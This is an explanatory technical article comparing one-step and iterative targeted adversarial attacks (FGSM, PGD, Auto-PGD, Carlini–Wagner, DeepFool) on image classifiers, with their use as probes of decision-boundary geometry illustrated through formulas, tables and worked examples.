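# One-step targeted adversarial attacks compared with iterative attacks as probes of classifier decision boundaries

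## Image classifiers, decision boundaries and targeted attacks

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "airplane". A targeted adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier gives it a label the attacker picked in advance. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sorts attacks by the number of gradients they compute. A gradient here is roughly a list of which pixels to brighten and which to darken. A one-step attack computes one gradient and changes the image once, while an iterative attack takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each.

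Researchers use adversarial attacks to study classifiers as well as to break them. A successful attack finds a place near the original image where the classifier's answer changes, and the set of all such places is the decision boundary. A one-step attack computes a single gradient and gives a rough estimate of where the boundary lies, while an iterative attack usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation. How much a one-step attack can reveal about the boundary depends on the boundary's shape, so the shape needs to be discussed first.

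### From pixels to a class

A classifier treats an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image. In what follows, "pixel" means one of these numbers. A 28 by 28 greyscale image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and a 32 by 32 colour image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network first computes a raw score Z(x)ᵢ, the logit, for each class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

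F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. If three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the image gets the first label. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the logits alone determine where the label changes.

### Regions and boundaries

The decision region of a class is the set of all images that get its label. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, define the decision boundary as the set of points whose every neighbourhood contains two points with different predictions. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines it as the set of points where two or more classes tie for the highest score. The two definitions give the same set except in unusual cases. The second is more convenient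 for analysing attacks, because the distance to the boundary is then the distance an image must move before another class's logit equals that of the predicted class.

A classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes, and each pair can have its own part of the decision boundary. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the label between those two, and the whole boundary as the union over all pairs. A tie between "cat" and "dog" counts only where no other class scores higher than both, and some pairs may share no boundary.

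Flat drawings of decision regions are misleading because they show only a few neighbouring regions near any one point, while a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) includes a picture of regions of several classes in a slice of pixel space around one photograph of a dog. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) points out that a region can be large and connected even when a slight change moves an image out of it.

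An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so it is a search for the shortest way out of the image's current classification region. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) defines this shortest way out as the smallest vector r for which x + r gets a different label from x, and notes that r meets the boundary at a right angle. A targeted attack is a search for the nearest point in one particular region, which may be much farther away. With ten classes, every correctly classified image has nine such distances, and the smallest is the untargeted distance. A handwritten 4 might be close to the region for 9 and far from the region for 0, with other digits' regions in between.

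The choice of target therefore strongly affects the result. Carlini and Wagner report each test with a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Others target only the least-likely class, the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Success rates against random and least-likely targets measure different things, even when the attack, the classifier and the images are identical.

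### Gradients and access to the model

To steer an image towards a class, an attacker needs a measure that falls as the classifier's probability for that class rises. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives class y for image x. In the example above, the loss is about 3.17 for the third class, which has a probability of 4.2%, and 0.17 for the leading class.

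Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, while an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y). This gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the gradient efficiently. A single backward pass computes all 784 or 3,072 entries.

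The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the image where it is computed, so the best direction may change once the image has moved. A one-step attack uses the gradient at the original image for the entire move, while an iterative attack recomputes it after each step. If the loss were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and recomputing it would make no difference.

Computing this gradient exactly requires white-box access, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The definition from the US standards agency NIST (2025) also includes knowledge of the training data. White-box access is a strong assumption for a criminal, but it is common for researchers testing their own networks. It also makes for a more demanding test, since Carlini and colleagues note that robustness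 to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, who lack this knowledge, but not the reverse. A black-box attacker can still compute an attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the model under attack, which is called transfer.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the difference between the attacked image and the original, pixel by pixel, and n for the number of pixels. Three measures of distortion recur in this literature:

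- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The root mean square is √(Σ δᵢ² / n), which is L2 divided by √n.

They can rank the same changes quite differently. On a 784-pixel image with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Half the pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.071 |
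| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 0.036 |

Most of the attacks compared here work under an L∞ limit, ε, which caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels changed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard one-step attack, changes every pixel by the full ε, except for pixels that are already as dark or as bright as they can get. Apart from those pixels, it therefore produces the largest L2 distortion that ε allows. An iterative attack with the same ε can change many pixels by less, so its L2 distortion can be smaller, and this difference is not visible in a comparison that reports only ε.

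*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) and *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) both measure distortion by the root mean square. Carlini and Wagner use the same name for their L2 distance, but under their definition a single pixel going from black to white counts as 1.0, so they do not divide by the number of pixels. The two quantities differ by a factor of 28 on a 784-pixel image and about 55 on a 3,072-pixel one. All of these norms only approximate what people see, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

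The value of ε also depends on the pixel scale. Image files usually store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A common budget for colour images, used for instance in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale, which is ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Multiplying by 255 does not give the change in the original image if the pixels were rescaled in another way. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on small colour images that they had preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

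### Hitting the target and causing an error

Suppose a researcher attacks 100 correctly classified images of dogs, aiming to have each one labelled "airplane". The classifier then labels 30 of them "airplane", gives 40 another wrong label, and still labels 30 "dog". The target hit rate, which is the share of attacked images that get the chosen label, is 30%, while the error rate, which is the share that get any wrong label, is 70%. The error rate is always at least as high as the target hit rate. The 40 images that make up the difference are also informative, because the attack pushed them across a decision boundary but not into the target region.

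The reported result of a "targeted attack" can be either the error rate or the target hit rate. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two and call the target hit rate the "matching rate". *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin and colleagues) reports the classifier's accuracy under targeted attacks. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the error rate but not the target hit rate. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a target class only to guide the search and counts any misclassification along the way as a success. That is sensible for testing whether a classifier is safe, but mapping the boundary with one particular class requires knowing whether the attack reached that class.

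The starting images also need checking, because a classifier that is right 80% of the time misclassifies 20% of images before any attack. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that all five of their networks classified correctly, but Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

Researchers can set up the experiment in two ways. In a fixed-budget test, they choose ε beforehand and count how often the attack succeeds within it. In a minimum-distortion test, they look for the smallest change that makes the attack succeed, then report the mean or median over many images. *AttackBench* (2024) describes the goal and constraint as swapped between the two. A fixed-budget attack optimises the loss subject to a limit on the size of δ, while a minimum-distortion attack minimises the size of δ subject to the label being wrong (or, for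 a targeted attack, being the target).

If five images have smallest L∞ distances to the target region of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, a perfect attack with a budget of 8/255 hits the target on three of them. The fixed-budget result is therefore 60%, and the minimum-distortion result is a median of 0.03. Scionis and colleagues combine the two designs in what they call a robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of images that keep their correct label against the size of change allowed. A fixed-budget test gives one point on that curve. Since the curves of two classifiers can cross, the one that looks more robust at one ε may look less robust at another. Their curve concerns any wrong label, but the same construction works for a single target class.

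One-step attacks can be used with a fixed budget or to find the shortest step that works. If the researcher keeps the direction of the single gradient and varies only the length of the step, all the resulting images lie on one line, which is easy to search. Liu and colleagues did this in their transfer tests. They searched in small increments instead of repeatedly halving the interval, because the adversarial images on such a line can fall into several separate stretches.

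A practical attack may not find the smallest change that works, so every measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance. If an attack reaches the target region with a change of 0.03, the region is at most 0.03 from the image. If it fails, the region may be further away, or the search may have been poor. When a one-step attack misses a target and an iterative attack hits it within the same size limit, the region was within reach and the one-step attack failed to find it. Much of what the comparison can show about boundaries depends on this inference.

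### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including deer, dogs and horses. The version of ImageNet used for these tests has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images.

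The number of classes affects how useful it is to choose a target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, observed that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, so they aimed at unlikely classes to get more interesting mistakes. They thought untargeted attacks were sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few and very distinct classes. That is fair if the aim is to show that a classifier can be wrong, but less convincing for a study of boundaries, because an MNIST image's distance to each of the nine other digits is a separate piece of information.

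### Where the attacks came from

NIST traces the idea of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two groups that showed in 2004 that senders could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently used gradients to construct attacks systematically. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" and already posed a targeted, minimum-distortion problem for deep networks: find the image closest to x that the network labels l. They solved it approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose iterative optimiser that was too slow to produce attacked images in bulk during training.

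Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM a year later, in an untargeted form, largely to avoid that computation. They argued that one gradient should be enough because networks behave almost linearly, and the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio split the single step into many small ones. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* aimed the iterative version at the least likely class, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* presented a one-step attack on the same class alongside it. The two attacks share a loss, a target and a perturbation budget, and differ only in whether they take one step or many, with a fresh gradient at each.

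## How one-step and iterative attacks aim at a chosen class

Here, s is an image's correct class and t is the class the attacker has picked. A targeted attack lowers J(x, t), the cross-entropy loss for the target, and so raises the probability of t. Searching every image within ε of the original for the one with the lowest loss is infeasible in 3,072 dimensions, so the attacks below use the gradient of the loss instead.

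### One step towards the target

Let g be the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, t), with one entry gᵢ per pixel. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ, t) ≈ J(x, t) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The sum has one term per pixel, and an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can settle each pixel without regard to the others. Where gᵢ is positive, darkening the pixel lowers the loss, and the best choice is to darken it by the full ε. Where gᵢ is negative, the best choice is to brighten it by the full ε. Together these choices give the one-step targeted attack, which Kurakin and colleagues write as

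x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The linear approximation predicts that this change will lower the loss by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, the most that any change within the budget can achieve. That sum grows with the number of pixels, which is why changes too small to see can have a large effect, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out for linear models. Suppose the entries of g have an average absolute value of 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image and the budget is 8/255. The predicted fall is then 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05, or about 4.8, enough to multiply the target's probability by more than 100. Whether the real loss falls that far depends on how close to linear it is between x and x′.

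Untargeted FGSM uses the correct class and the opposite sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, s))

The untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct class, while the targeted attack decreases the loss for the target class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes targeted FGSM as a single step of gradient descent on J(x′, t) within the perturbation budget.

The sign function comes from the L∞ limit. If the budget instead limits the L2 distance, the best move on the linear approximation is along the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length:

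x′ = x − ε · g / ‖g‖₂

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the untargeted form of this attack under the name "Fast Gradient L2". The two versions can spread the same amount of change very differently. Take an image of three pixels with gradient entries 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and give both attacks an L2 distance of 0.173:

| Attack | Change to each pixel | L∞ | Predicted fall in loss |
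|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Normalised gradient | −0.168, +0.042, −0.008 | 0.168 | 0.36 |

The normalised gradient puts most of the change where the loss is steepest. The sign version changes the first and third pixels equally, though the first affects the loss twenty times as much. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, consider this a loss of information. In their ImageNet experiments, attacks that used the sign needed more total change on average than attacks that used the gradient directly. Under an L∞ limit, however, the sign version is the right one for a single step, because the normalised version would exceed the limit on the first pixel.

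### The two gradients compared

The targeted and untargeted attacks differ in more than their direction. Write zₖ for the logit of class k and pₖ for its probability. Cross-entropy is then J(x, t) = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ), and differentiating it gives:

- Targeted: ∇J(x, t) = Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ − ∇zₜ
- Untargeted: ∇J(x, s) = Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ − ∇zₛ

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the targeted gradient equals the sum of pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇zₜ) over every class k except t. The weights pₖ in that sum add up to 1 − pₜ. The untargeted gradient is the same sum with s in place of t, so its weights add up to 1 − pₛ.

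When a classifier labels an image correctly with 99.9% confidence and gives the target class a probability of 0.01%, the weights in the targeted gradient add up to 0.9999 and those in the untargeted gradient add up to 0.001. The targeted gradient is close to ∇zₛ − ∇zₜ, the direction that closes the gap between the two logits fastest, while the untargeted gradient is nearly zero.

Ozbulak and colleagues prove the targeted case by taking limits. When the classifier confidently assigns an image to another class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss approaches the difference between the logit gradients of that class and the target. The gradient weakens as the classifier becomes unsure, and approaches zero as it becomes confident in the target. A targeted attack on cross-entropy therefore starts with a strong gradient that shrinks as the attack succeeds, while an untargeted attack starts with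 a weak gradient that grows as the correct class loses probability.

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) measured the untargeted gradient of an undefended model on the CIFAR-10 test images. The gradient's squared L2 norm averaged 23.6 over correctly classified images and about 7,400 over misclassified ones. The smallest value was 3 × 10⁻³².

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny gradient does no harm as long as its signs are right. But if the computer rounds a component to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel does not change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model on which this happened to almost every pixel. Their untargeted cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a targeted attack with a different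 loss lowered it to 41.2%. In a separate test, they divided the model's logits by a constant, which does not change its predicted labels, and an ordinary untargeted attack then measured its robustness much more accurately. By the formula above, a targeted attack on plain cross-entropy should also have avoided the problem, because its gradient does not shrink when the model is confident.

In the formula, an untargeted attack weights each wrong class by its probability, so if the runner-up holds most of the probability not assigned to the correct class, untargeted FGSM is close to a targeted attack on the runner-up. With only two classes, both attacks produce the same image because their gradients point in opposite directions and the two formulas apply them with opposite signs. With three or more classes, the images can differ.

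### Choosing the target

Kurakin and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the target class in their one-step attack. "Step l.l." uses the least likely class, and "step rnd." uses a random one. Neither needs the correct label to compute its gradient, which matters when the attacked images are used for training.

Wang and Zhang take the opposite end of the ranking. Their "most confusing" class is the wrong class with the lowest loss, and so the highest probability. They compared the rules on three CIFAR-10 models that had already gone through adversarial training, with one step of ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Accuracy under attack came out as follows:

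| Model trained against | Untargeted FGSM | Most confusing target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 55.8% | 55.4% | 75.5% |
| Least likely target | 46.6% | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| Most confusing target | 62.6% | 63.9% | 80.1% |

Targeting the most confusing class raises the error rate about as much as untargeted FGSM does, as expected from the gradients, while targeting the least likely class raises it much less. Wang and Zhang say this is because a slight change can rarely turn an image into a visually very different class. These figures give error rates, but not how often the classifier predicted the target class.

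Carlini and Wagner have to try every wrong class to find the easiest and hardest targets. On ImageNet, they approximate this by trying 100 random classes out of 1,000.

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe MultiTargeted, which runs an iterative attack on each wrong class in turn, maximising zₜ − zₛ, and counts any misclassification as a success. It can find errors that an ordinary untargeted attack misses, because an untargeted attack may move towards a class it cannot reach within the budget and never try one it could. Gowal and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, one run per wrong class always finds an error if one exists within the budget. When there are too many classes to try them all, the attacker can target only the highest-scoring wrong ones.

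AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein built, works in a similar way. Two of its four attacks are targeted and run against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on MNIST and CIFAR-10 means all of them. One of the two maximises this loss:

−(zₛ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

Here z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so very large logits alone cannot defeat the attack. Croce and Hein chose targeted versions because these usually found more errors than untargeted ones on colour images, though not on MNIST.

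MultiTargeted and AutoAttack are less suited to locating the region of one particular class. Once zₜ exceeds zₛ, the classifier has made an error, but a third class may score higher than both. To land in the region of t, an attack has to compare zₜ with the highest of all the other logits, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does.

### Many small steps

The iterative least-likely class method of Kurakin and colleagues repeats the one-step attack with a smaller step α:

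x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, t))}

The Clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the range from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. The basic iterative method is the untargeted counterpart. It uses the gradient for the correct class and adds the gradient-sign step instead of subtracting it.

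Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε with a few steps to spare.

The first of these steps goes in the same direction as the one-step attack because both use the gradient at x. The attacks diverge at the second step if any entry of the gradient has changed sign. Suppose the iterative attack brightens the pixel that starts at 100 for the first five steps and darkens it for the next five. The pixel ends at 100 again, whereas the one-step attack would have moved it to 108 based on the first gradient. Such reversals explain how an iterative attack can cause less L2 distortion than a one-step attack with the same ε.

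Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a software package for attacks, passes on the view of PGD's inventors that the basic iterative method essentially is PGD. The usual difference is a random starting point. The targeted form, which *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) sets out for an L∞ budget, runs as follows:

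1. Pick a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of J for the target class at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α against the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result back, which for an L∞ budget means clipping each pixel as above.
5. Repeat from the second step until the steps run out.

For other norms, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the steepest direction in that norm and projects onto a region shaped to match the norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) presents the untargeted attack in this form, with one formula that covers both the sign and the normalised gradient.

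With a random start, the attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result, since runs from different points can end in different places. Runs from the same point would all follow the same path. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from these restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

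PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in late 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Its step size is awkward to set. A common choice is ε/10, but Gowal and colleagues report that the usual combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step size was never the best on any dataset or model they tested over a year. They start instead with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its steps to earlier gradients, and shrink the step size during the run.

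Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD chooses the step size automatically. It starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. This lets the attack explore the permitted region early on and later search more finely near a promising point.

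### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attacks so far work within a fixed budget, while Carlini and Wagner's is a minimum-distortion attack. It minimises a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for the distance still to go:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The function f is a margin loss, equal to the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive outside the target region and zero on its boundary. For an image with logits of 4, 2 and 1 and the third class as target, f is 3. The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the attack should push. Carlini and Wagner normally set it to 0, so the push stops at the boundary and the first term shrinks the change.

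On a confidently classified image, the gradient of f is ∇zₛ − ∇zₜ, and the targeted cross-entropy gradient approaches the same value. A one-step attack would therefore produce nearly the same image with either loss. The losses differ further along the path, where several classes have substantial probability, because cross-entropy blends their gradients while the margin loss uses only the leading class's.

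The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping distortion low. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with more distortion. They use a form of binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. For 70% of the images in their test, that value gave a distortion within 5% of the lowest they could find, and for 98% it was within 30%.

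Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step can disrupt an optimiser such as Adam, so Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which is valid for any w, and optimise w instead. At the end they round the pixels to whole numbers on the 0 to 255 scale. If rounding makes the attack fail, they fix it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

They compared seven choices of the loss f on MNIST. With random targets, attacks using the margin loss or cross-entropy always reached the target, with mean L2 distortions of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Attacks using three losses built directly on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

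Carlini and Wagner argue that no single c suits the whole path because some of these losses have a tiny gradient near the original image and a much larger one near the target region. This explanation fits a loss built on pₜ itself, whose gradient contains pₜ as a factor. It fits cross-entropy poorly, because the logarithm cancels that factor and the gradient is near full strength at the start. The measured gap in distortion is real, but it probably needs another explanation.

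### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced DeepFool, which also looks for a small change but calculates the length of each step. It treats every logit as a linear function around the current image, which makes each boundary with another class a flat surface. It moves the image to the nearest of these surfaces and repeats with new gradients until the label changes. A final 2% overshoot carries the image across the boundary.

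The original version is untargeted, since it heads for whichever boundary looks nearest. Fixing the class gives a targeted step, and the targeted attack called FAB in AutoAttack linearises only the boundary between the correct class and the target. For an L∞ distance, the calculation changes every pixel by

(zₛ − zₜ) / ‖∇zₛ − ∇zₜ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If the logits differ by 6 and the entries of the gradient difference add up to 400 in absolute value, the step is 0.015 per pixel, or about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each pixel moves in the direction that targeted FGSM would choose on a confidently classified image. One gradient calculation thus yields an estimate of the distance to the boundary as well as a direction, and the later iterations correct both.

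### What each attack costs

Most of the computation in these attacks goes into passing the image forwards through the network and the gradient back. The number of gradients is therefore a fair measure of cost, and it does not depend on the computer. For one image and one target, with one row per common or published setting:

| Attack | Setting | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-step targeted attack | One step | 1 |
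| Iterative least-likely class | ε = 8 or 16 | 10 or 20 |
| PGD | 7 to 100 steps, one start | 7 to 100 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD in AutoAttack | 100 steps | 100 |
| MultiTargeted, longest CIFAR-10 run | 1,000 steps, 20 starts | 20,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 values of c, 10,000 steps each | 200,000 |

The last figure, 10,000 steps, is usually more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner note that Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

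Mapping boundaries by attacking each of the 10,000 MNIST test images towards all nine wrong digits takes 90,000 gradients with the one-step attack, 9 million with 100 steps of PGD and 18 billion with the full Carlini–Wagner search.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed untargeted attacks on six networks. DeepFool took roughly four to ten times as long per image as FGSM. On the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack took at least 140 times as long as FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network, FGSM took 0.18 seconds, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

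Croce and Hein conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. They found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps do not give better final results. A 1,000-step attack with a badly chosen step size can miss a region that Auto-PGD finds in 100 steps.

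## What theory says about a single gradient step

An iterative attack computes many gradients, and the later ones help only if they differ from the first. The easiest case to analyze is a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels. With two classes, an attacker needs only the first gradient, but with three, a single step can miss the target class at every perturbation budget, even though the logits are still linear.

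### Two classes

Write each logit as zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ, where wₖ holds one weight per pixel and bₖ is a constant. As before, s is the correct class and t is the target. The gradient of zₜ − zₛ is wₜ − wₛ at every image, so the step length that DeepFool estimates under an L∞ limit is exact here. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the image reaches the boundary at

ε = (zₛ − zₜ) / ‖wₜ − wₛ‖₁

and no smaller budget is enough. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient always points along wₛ − wₜ, so targeted FGSM raises zₜ − zₛ by ε‖wₜ − wₛ‖₁, the most the budget allows. An iterative attack makes the same move in instalments.

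Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier, a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered by a one-step attack with ε = 0.25.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. If an attacker brightened or darkened each pixel by ε at random, the logit difference would typically move by about ε‖wₜ − wₛ‖₂. When the weights are all of similar size, FGSM moves it √n times as far, or 28 times as far on an MNIST image.

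### A third class

With more than two classes, raising zₜ above zₛ is not enough, because another class's score may rise faster. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a single change usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once. A classifier of three-pixel images shows what can go wrong. The image is x = 0, and pixel values are unbounded.

| Class | Logit at x = 0 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
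| s (correct) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| t (target) | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| j (bystander) | 0 | (3, 3, −2) |

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for t is about (−0.57, −0.57, −1.11). All three entries are negative, so targeted FGSM brightens every pixel by ε. The logit of s stays at 2, that of t becomes 3ε and that of j becomes 4ε. The label changes to j once ε passes 0.5. Because j stays ahead of t at every larger ε, no budget produces the target label.

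An iterative attack with small steps starts along the same line. When each pixel has risen by about 0.33, j's logit has reached 1.31, and j has enough probability to reverse the first two entries of the gradient. The third pixel then keeps rising, which raises t's logit and lowers j's, while the first two rise just fast enough to hold j's logit near 1.31. With ε = 1, the attack settles near (0.55, 0.55, 1) and reaches its target, because t has a logit of 2.10 there, compared with 2 for s and 1.31 for j.

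The choice of loss also matters. The table gives the final label at three budgets, using the margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack in the last column:

| Budget ε | One step | Many steps, cross-entropy | Many steps, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | s | s | s |
| 0.85 | j | s | t |
| 1 | j | t | t |

The target region begins at ε = 0.8, at the point (0.6, 0.6, 0.8), where all three logits equal 2. The two-class formula gives 0.67, which is too small because it leaves out j. An attack on the margin loss reaches the region at ε = 0.8. An attack on cross-entropy needs about 0.94, because it keeps pushing down the probability of j even when that is already below the probability of t. At ε = 0.85 the one-step attack causes an error and the iterative attack on cross-entropy does not, though neither hits the target. The one-step attack would therefore look better by error rate at ε =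 0.85, while the iterative attack would look better by target hit rate at ε = 1.

The single step fails partly because it uses only the sign of the gradient. The gradient is about twice as large for the third pixel as for the other two, and taking the sign discards that difference. If the attacker moves the image in proportion to the gradient instead, a single step reaches t at about (0.51, 0.51, 0.98). But the gradient is larger for the third pixel only because j already has 10.7% of the probability. If the logit of s were 10 instead of 2, the gradient would point almost exactly along (1, 1, 1), and neither kind of step would reach t at any size.

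For a linear classifier, both losses are convex functions of the image, as Gowal and colleagues point out in their analysis of untargeted attacks. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a targeted attack, which minimizes its loss, reaches the lowest loss within the budget from any starting point if its steps are small enough. An untargeted attack maximizes its loss and can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest loss within the budget. Gowal and colleagues ran a million trials on random linear classifiers with three classes, giving ordinary PGD two random starts. When an error existed within the budget, PGD found it 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% when just one of the wrong classes was within reach.

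The linear case also gives a test for curvature. When the logits are linear, a step along the sign of wₜ − wₛ raises zₜ − zₛ as much as the budget allows. If any image within the budget has label t, then zₜ must also exceed zₛ after that one step, so the one-step image cannot still have label s. Therefore, if a one-step attack on a confidently classified image leaves the label unchanged but an iterative attack with the same budget reaches the target, the logits cannot be linear over that range. If the one-step image lands in a third class instead, curvature may not be the cause of the miss.

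### Curvature

In a neural network the gradient varies from image to image. The next term in the approximation of the loss measures how fast:

J(x + δ, t) ≈ J(x, t) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient at x, and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each entry of g changes as each pixel changes. For targeted FGSM, δ = −ε · sign(g), and the predicted change in the loss is

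−ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε²q, where q = sign(g)ᵀ H sign(g)

A one-step attack acts on the first term and ignores the second. Doubling ε doubles the first and quadruples the second, so curvature that hardly matters at a small budget can dominate at a large one. Take the CIFAR-10 image from earlier, whose gradient entries averaged 0.05 in absolute value, and suppose that q is 4,000:

| ε (0 to 255 scale) | Fall predicted by the gradient | Lost to curvature | Net fall in loss |
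|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.49 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 4.82 | 1.97 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 9.64 | 7.87 | 1.76 |

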